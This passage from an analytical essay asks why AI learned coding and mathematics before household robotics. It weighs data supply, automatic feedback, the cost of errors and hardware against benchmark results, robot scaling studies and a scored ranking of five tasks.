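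Narayanan warned that people who believe the paradox may assume that robots will improve slowly and that there is no hurry to prepare for them. Anyone who made the same assumption about vision in 2011 was wrong within two years. Vision researchers could collect millions of labeled photographs from the internet, an advantage that robotics may lack, but that advantage has to do with data rather than evolution.

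### Open-ended reasoning after 2026

Narayanan also doubted the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for machines. The programs Moravec admired in the 1980s worked only in closed worlds with a complete set of rules, such as arranging blocks on a table. Real problems require common sense, which Moravec himself had called hard. In January 2026, Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved". He added that much of his writing rests on the idea that "superhuman AI reasoning is a myth".

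The mathematics of 2026, above all the Navier–Stokes proof, is hard to reconcile with that last claim. But Narayanan had also suggested why reasoning might stay limited, and the proofs fit his explanation. AI became good at chess because a program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one. No one can grade millions of legal arguments that way. Mathematics turned out to be closer to chess than to law, because a computer can check every step of a proof. AI research is somewhere in between, since an experiment gives a measurable result but someone has to decide which experiments are worth running.

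Long office tasks support him more clearly. *OSWorld 2.0* gave AI agents 108 computer jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One job is to file an expense claim, which requires the agent to read the company's policy, match receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, find the employee's details in an old report, and handle a new email that may arrive halfway through. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, finished 20.6 percent of the jobs, though it earned 54.8 percent when partial work counted. None of the models whose results were broken down by length finished any job that takes a person more than 163 minutes. Agents were weakest when they had to work out something the instructions left unstated, keep track of many items, or choose between conflicting records.

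Developers have released stronger models since that test in June, so the figures are probably already too low. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, including Narayanan, point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can overstate AI's abilities because they favor tasks that are easy to specify and grade, and can understate them because they often run on small budgets.

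By late 2026, the same generation of AI could do original mathematics and still lose track of an expense claim. Narayanan's statement was out of date for mathematics within months, but it remained fair for much ordinary office work. Moravec's distinction between reasoning and movement can't explain this difference, because neither task requires a body.

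## What explains the order: data, feedback, errors and hardware

If the need for a body can't explain why AI proves theorems but loses track of expense claims, something else must shape the order in which it learns tasks. The four usual explanations are that AI learns a task early if there are plenty of recorded examples, if a computer can check the results, if mistakes do little harm, or if the task needs no new machines.

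All four explanations sound reasonable, and each is easy to fit to an order that everyone already knows. Applying each one to the same pairs of tasks is a harder test: coding and fiction, coding and driving, warehouse robots and home robots, and translation and laundry. Warehouse robots clearly came before home robots, and translation before laundry folding. The order is less clear for the other two pairs. Models wrote readable fiction slightly before useful code, but coding then pulled ahead. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public before programmers could try Copilot, but AI coding has since spread much further.

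### Data

Language models learned from text that people had written for other reasons. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate that the usable stock of text is about 300 trillion tokens, a thousand times what GPT-3 trained on.

A robot needs recordings that pair what its cameras saw with how its motors moved, and people weren't already producing these in the course of other activities. The recordings are usually made by a person operating a robot by remote control, so each hour of data takes an hour of both the person's and the robot's time. Potter adds that the operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction of the recordings turn out to be useful.

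In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large model that handles text and images. The largest collection of robot data reported by then came to only about one year.

Companies have since narrowed the gap, mainly by recording people instead of robots. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data, growing by 10,000 a week. Five months later, the company's *GEN-1* reported more than half a million hours, collected with cheap devices that people wear while they work. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used hand-held grippers with cameras, so that a person's movements resemble a robot's. Dyna Robotics moved furthest from robot recordings by using ordinary first-person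 video.

| Collection | Date | Hours | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and images for a large model | 2025 | 880 million | Time a person would need to read and view them |
| Largest robot collection in Goldberg's comparison | August 2025 | 9,000 | Video with motor positions |
| Generalist | November 2025 | 270,000 | Handling of objects in homes and workplaces |
| Generalist | April 2026 | 500,000 | The same, enlarged |
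| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | July 2026 | 100,000 | People using hand-held grippers |
| Dyna Robotics | August 2026 | 1 million | First-person video |

Even the largest of these is almost 900 times smaller than the one in the first row. An hour of video without motor positions is also probably less useful to a robot than an hour with them.

The supply of data explains well why AI could translate before it could fold laundry, because the web is full of translated text but had almost no motor data from robots folding shirts. It also fits the arrival of robots in warehouses before homes. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has collected 22 years of robot data from machines that sorted more than 100 million packages, and no company has a comparable fleet in people's homes. But data can't explain why coding overtook fiction, since libraries and the web hold at least as many stories as programs.

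Driving is the hardest case for this explanation, because if the amount of data decided the order, driverless cars should be common. Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026. If they averaged 20 miles an hour, that is about 13.5 million hours, more than ten times the largest collection of recordings for robots. Companies could also gather driving data long before any car could drive itself, by putting sensors on cars that people drove.

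Data on rare situations is still scarce, however many ordinary miles the cars record. But a gap in the data that shows up once in a million miles matters only if a mistake there is serious, so explaining the order by this scarcity also relies on the third explanation.

### Feedback

Training a model only to imitate people does little to make it better than they are. To go further, it has to try things and learn from the results, which engineers call *reinforcement learning*. This is easiest when a computer can check the answer.

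Suppose the task is to write a program that passes certain tests. The model writes 16 different programs, and a computer runs the tests on each one. A program gets a reward *r* of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. In a simple version of the method, engineers then subtract the group's average reward:

*A*<sub>i</sub> = *r*<sub>i</sub> − *r̄*

If four of the 16 programs pass, the average is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes the text of the successful programs more likely and that of the failures less likely, in proportion to these scores. Over many problems, the model becomes more likely to use approaches that lead to success. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that models trained this way learn to break a problem into intermediate steps without anyone showing them how (quoted in Willison, 2025).

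If all 16 programs fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. Trial and error therefore works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, and imitation produced models that did. OpenAI's Codex solved 70 percent of its test problems at least once in 100 attempts, so it would have had plenty of successes to learn from.

In another passage that Willison quoted, Karpathy gives three conditions for practice. Each attempt must be able to start from scratch, it must be practical to make many attempts, and the good ones must be rewarded automatically. Coding meets all three, and so do proofs that a computer can check. Fiction doesn't meet the third, because no program can reliably distinguish good stories from bad ones. The first two are hard to meet when folding laundry. Someone has to crumple the shirt again after each attempt, and at two minutes per attempt, a robot would need two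 weeks of nonstop folding to make 10,000 of them. By contrast, a thousand computers could test 10,000 short programs in ten seconds if each test took a second.

This explanation is the only one of the four that accounts for coding overtaking fiction. It also led to a forecast that came true. In November 2025, ten months before OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof, Karpathy wrote that AI might pass the best experts in mathematics and code but lagged in creative and strategic work. The passage appears in a longer copy of his text on MarketNews.

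The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a bolder forecast in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He expects AI to solve, within a few years, any solvable problem that meets five conditions, which mostly concern how easily a computer can check an answer. That may be too strong, because a check can be harder to write than it looks. A program can pass every test and still be slow, insecure or impossible for anyone else to maintain. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* warns that checking might even be harder than training the models.

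Feedback explains the other pairs less well. Anyone can see whether a shirt is folded, and a camera can probably judge it too, while a sentence may have many good translations. If ease of checking alone set the order, folding laundry would have come before translation. Automatic checking also had little to do with the original reversal, because GPT-3, Codex and the image generators of 2022 learned mostly by imitation. Data better explains that period, and feedback better explains what happened to code and mathematics afterward.

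### The cost of errors

A system that is usually right can be useful for writing long before it is fit to drive, because a bad draft wastes a minute of the reader's time, while a misjudged turn may kill a passenger.

Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If a task has *n* steps and a machine gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of completing the whole task is

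*P* = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

If each step of a task succeeds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. At 99.99 percent reliability, it is about 99 percent. A robot that seems nearly perfect in a short demonstration may therefore fail most of the time at a longer task, such as tidying a kitchen.

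The formula assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. If a machine that is 99 percent reliable at each step notices nine in ten of its mistakes and can redo those steps, it completes the 100 steps about 90 percent of the time instead of 37 percent. Coding agents can recover this way because they can run the tests, see what broke and restore the old version of a file, whereas a robot that drops and breaks a glass cannot restore it.

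Driving requires far more than 99 percent reliability. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a November 2026 release from the American road safety agency, estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of the year, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. That is one death every 98 million miles. Driving that far at 30 miles an hour would take about 370 years without stopping. If a driver makes one decision a second, there is about one death per 12 billion decisions, a reliability of about 99.99999999 percent.

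This overstates the difficulty, since most bad decisions on the road hurt nobody. But even if only one bad decision in a million were fatal, a driver would have to get about 99.99 percent of all decisions right to match the current death rate. Claude Opus 4.5 was a useful programming tool even though it fixed only 81 percent of the faults in a standard test, because a programmer could discard a failed fix and ask for another.

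The harm an error can do best explains the gap between coding and driving, and it also explains the gap between warehouse and home robots. Goldberg writes that Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour and that people then help remotely. A family would be less willing to accept a heavy robot that made mistakes that often near a baby.

The harm that errors cause doesn't explain why laundry came late, though. A badly folded shirt does almost no harm, and some mistranslations do much more. If harmful errors had held machines back, folding should have been one of the first household jobs to be automated. Fiction should also have stayed ahead of code, because a dull paragraph does less damage than a bug in a payment system. The harm that matters seems to come from errors that nobody catches, and tests catch many bugs.

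### Hardware and deployment

A company can copy software immediately, but it has to build, deliver and maintain every robot, and perhaps get a permit for it. That is largely why ChatGPT spread so much faster than Waymo.

Even if the robots cost the same, an hour of work costs less in a warehouse than in a home because the warehouse robot works more hours a day. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 and lasts three years. If it sorts parcels for 20 hours a day, it costs about 90 cents per hour of work. If it does chores in one house for an hour a day, it costs about $18 per hour, before repairs. A household robot would have to be much cheaper or much more versatile to compete.

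Hardware explains how fast a capability spreads, but it explains less about when the capability first appears. A laboratory needs only one robot to show that a machine can fold any shirt, and many laboratories have had capable arms for years. Existing robots can do chores, though slowly, under a person's control that they can't do by themselves. Hardware doesn't explain the order of coding and fiction, since both run on the same computers.

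But hardware does affect capability indirectly, through data. Few people will buy a household robot that doesn't work, so there are few robots in homes to collect the data that would make them work. Cars avoided this problem because a car with a human driver is already useful. Ambi avoided it by starting with one narrow job. Goldberg calls the result a "data flywheel", in which working robots produce data that improves them and lets them take on related jobs, such as stacking packages after learning to sort them. Another way to get data is to record people at work, which needs no robots at first.

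### What forecasters could have known before 2020

All four explanations had been published, at least in part, before GPT-3. Kai-Fu Lee wrote in 2018 that software is easier to build and distribute than capable robots. In 2016, RAND researchers calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers. The carmakers that promised driverless fleets by 2021 could have taken both points more seriously.

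It is more surprising that forecasters did not foresee the effect of feedback. In 2013 Frey and Osborne wrote that computers do relatively well when the criteria for success "are quantifiable and can readily be evaluated". Their reason, that a programmer needs a precise specification, turned out to be wrong, but code and mathematics meet their criterion. By 2016 AlphaGo had also shown how much a system could improve through practice in a game with a clear winner. The researchers who answered that year's survey still put mathematical theorems last.

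Forecasters in 2013 could have known only part of the data explanation. Frey and Osborne had remarked in the same 2013 paper that machines might one day learn to program from databases of code. Forecasters could also see how much text was on the web, but they had no evidence that a network could learn to write, translate and summarize just by predicting the next word. GPT-2 provided that evidence in 2019. Before then, people had reason to think that machines would need labeled examples of each task, which would have made unlabeled text of little use.

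### Erdil's argument against extrapolation

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that forecasters might have made better use of these ideas if they had thought less about what AI could already do. He distinguishes between extending the recent progress of existing systems and asking how hard each task is, given the resources of the human brain, the available data and the difficulty of getting feedback. He thinks the first method works better for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, and the second for tasks it can't do yet.

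His best evidence is a table from a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng on what AI could and couldn't do. The table leaves out question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities that seemed most important nine years later. The popular book *Prediction Machines* made a similar mistake by treating the classifiers of the mid-2010s as the future of the field.

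Erdil finds the same habit in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7 percent to economic output in ten years. It starts from the 20 percent of work that language models could affect, assumes that only 23 percent of this is worth automating, and multiplies by the productivity gain on those tasks:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.176 ≈ 0.8 percent

Erdil accepts this as a fair estimate for better versions of the language models of the time. He objects that the first number is fixed, although AI keeps learning tasks it couldn't do before.

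To estimate difficulty directly, Erdil returns to his earlier comparison with the brain, which suggests that developers have enough computing power and data for most tasks and lack only a learning method as good as the brain's. He again expects AI to match people first where it has the biggest advantage in data and where human learning is not especially efficient. He takes a need for scientific skill as a sign that AI in general will do well, whereas one influential study had taken it as a sign that language models would struggle. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 support Erdil's view.

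The track records of the two methods are less one-sided than Erdil suggests. Moravec reasoned from the size of animal brains and expected robot housekeepers before machines that could reason. Kokotajlo started with GPT-3, asked what developers would do with it next, and got most of the following five years right. His results still fit Erdil's division of labor, since GPT-3 could already chat a little, and Kokotajlo did worst on research, which GPT-3 couldn't do at all. But reasoning from brains gave Moravec and Erdil nearly opposite orders, so it can't be reliable by itself. Its answer depends on which features of the brain the forecaster thinks are important.

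### Whether the robots' lag is temporary

Erdil's comparison with the brain suggests a way to check the data explanation. A person awake 16 hours a day has had about 175,000 hours of experience by age 30. Generalist has almost three times that much, yet its robots are far less dexterous than a 30-year-old. By this measure, robots need a better way to learn from experience more than they need additional experience. The comparison is a little unfair to the robots, because people feel what they touch and choose what to try next, while a model trained on recordings only observes what somebody else did.

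Poor methods can still work with enough data, as they did for language models. Three projects from 2026 measured how robots perform as their training data grows. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* tested chores such as tidying a sofa and putting away shoes, in places and with objects new to the robot. *EgoScale* scored how much of each task a robot completed after training on video of people's hands. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports Dyna's scores on 14 tasks. The columns can't be compared with each other because the tasks differ.

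| Hours of recordings | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | *EgoScale* | Dyna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | | |
| 1,000 | | 30% | 20% |
| 2,500 | 53% | | |
| 10,000 | 69% | | 28% |
| 20,000 | 75% | 71% | |
| 100,000 | | | 45% |
| 1 million | | | 53% |

Every column rises, and none has clearly leveled off. That is good evidence against the view that robots have hit a wall. It is weaker evidence that they will be reliable soon, since each further gain needs much more data than the last. Xiaomi's three results from 2,500 hours upward fit a simple rule for the failure rate *F* after *D* hours:

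*F* = 0.25 × (*D* / 20,000)<sup>−0.303</sup>

If the rule held, a 10 percent failure rate would take about 400,000 hours, roughly what the biggest collections already contain. A 1 percent failure rate would take about 800 million hours, which happens to be close to Goldberg's 100,000 years. Three data points from four chores are too few for a precise forecast, and the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

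At the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist reported in 2025, collecting 800 million hours would take about 1,500 years. But the task is easy to divide, and 400,000 people recording 2,000 hours each could finish in a year. At an assumed $10 an hour, they would cost $8 billion. The largest technology companies could spend that much if they were confident it would work.

They would also have to record the right things. *Teach and Grow* (2026), which reviews earlier work on scaling, notes that recording new objects and places often helps more than recording the same scene again. It adds that existing scaling laws mostly describe training before a robot goes to work. These laws don't directly measure how well a robot in use could build on its own experience, so they might miss a faster route.

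Delicate work is harder still. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, had a simulated robot arm learn to put a peg in a hole from different numbers of demonstrations. With a 10-millimeter gap between peg and hole, their results imply that cutting failures to a tenth takes about 25 times as many demonstrations. With a 5-millimeter gap it takes about 700 times as many, and with 4 millimeters about 180,000 times, though that last number is far outside the range they tested. They also estimated the number of demonstrations *N* needed for a given success rate at a gap of *P* millimeters:

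log *N* = *m* / (*P* − *c*) + *n*

Here *m* and *n* are constants, and *c* is the smallest gap the system could manage, about 2.35 millimeters for the peg. As *P* gets close to *c*, the required data grows without limit. Xu and colleagues found that adding a camera to the robot's wrist lowered *c*. Better hardware can therefore lower a limit that more data can't, so the four explanations are less separate than they look in the list.

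Some physical tasks have already become reliable in fixed conditions. Generalist reported 99 percent success on several jobs, including folding boxes and packing phones, after only about an hour of robot data for each. Its robot also folded T-shirts 86 times in a row, though a robot with a true success rate as low as 97 percent could plausibly do the same. The company ran these tests itself, on repeated tasks at a workstation. Still, its earlier model averaged 64 percent. On RoboDojo, a harder and more varied set of simulated tasks, the best result was only 14 percent, from Xiaomi's model.

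The main disagreement is about whether robots can practice in simulation. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models, with imitation on a huge scale and then trial and error in simulation. A simulated shirt is easy to crumple again after each attempt to fold it, so simulation would remove the biggest obstacle to practice. Goldberg answers that simulation works for walking and flying but is unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass. He also expects general-purpose robots eventually, but not soon. If simulations of contact with objects become accurate enough, robots could improve very quickly. Otherwise they will have to learn mostly from recordings and slow practice on real objects, and household work will probably lag behind factory work for years.

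### A predicted order for five tasks

The table gives each task 2 points where a factor favors early arrival, 1 where it is mixed, and 0 where it favors late arrival.

| Task | Data | Feedback | Errors | Hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Translation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Fiction | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Driving | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Folding laundry at home | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

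The predicted order is coding, then translation and fiction together, then driving, then laundry. This puts the three language tasks ahead of the two physical ones, and laundry is in fact last. It also puts coding ahead of fiction, which is correct for professional work but not for the first readable attempts.

The other predictions are less successful. Machine translation was in everyday use years before any model could write a program on request. The table places driving too late if the test is the first public service, because Waymo's opened before Copilot's preview, but about right if the test is how widely people use self-driving cars. The table also gives a novel the same score as a one-page story, although AI has written good pages but no comparably good novel. None of the four factors measures how long a system has to keep track of what it is doing, which is also something AI agents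 fail to do in office work.

Adding up the points is arbitrary too. Laundry gets two of its three points because mistakes are harmless, but that doesn't help a robot find the sleeves. Multiplying the scores would avoid this, but fiction, driving and laundry would all get zero, so they couldn't be ranked against each other. Also, someone who already knew the outcome chose the scores. A forecaster in 2015 could have defended most of them, including the 2 for feedback in coding, but would have had trouble justifying the 2 for data, because nobody had yet shown that a network could learn to program by reading other people's code.
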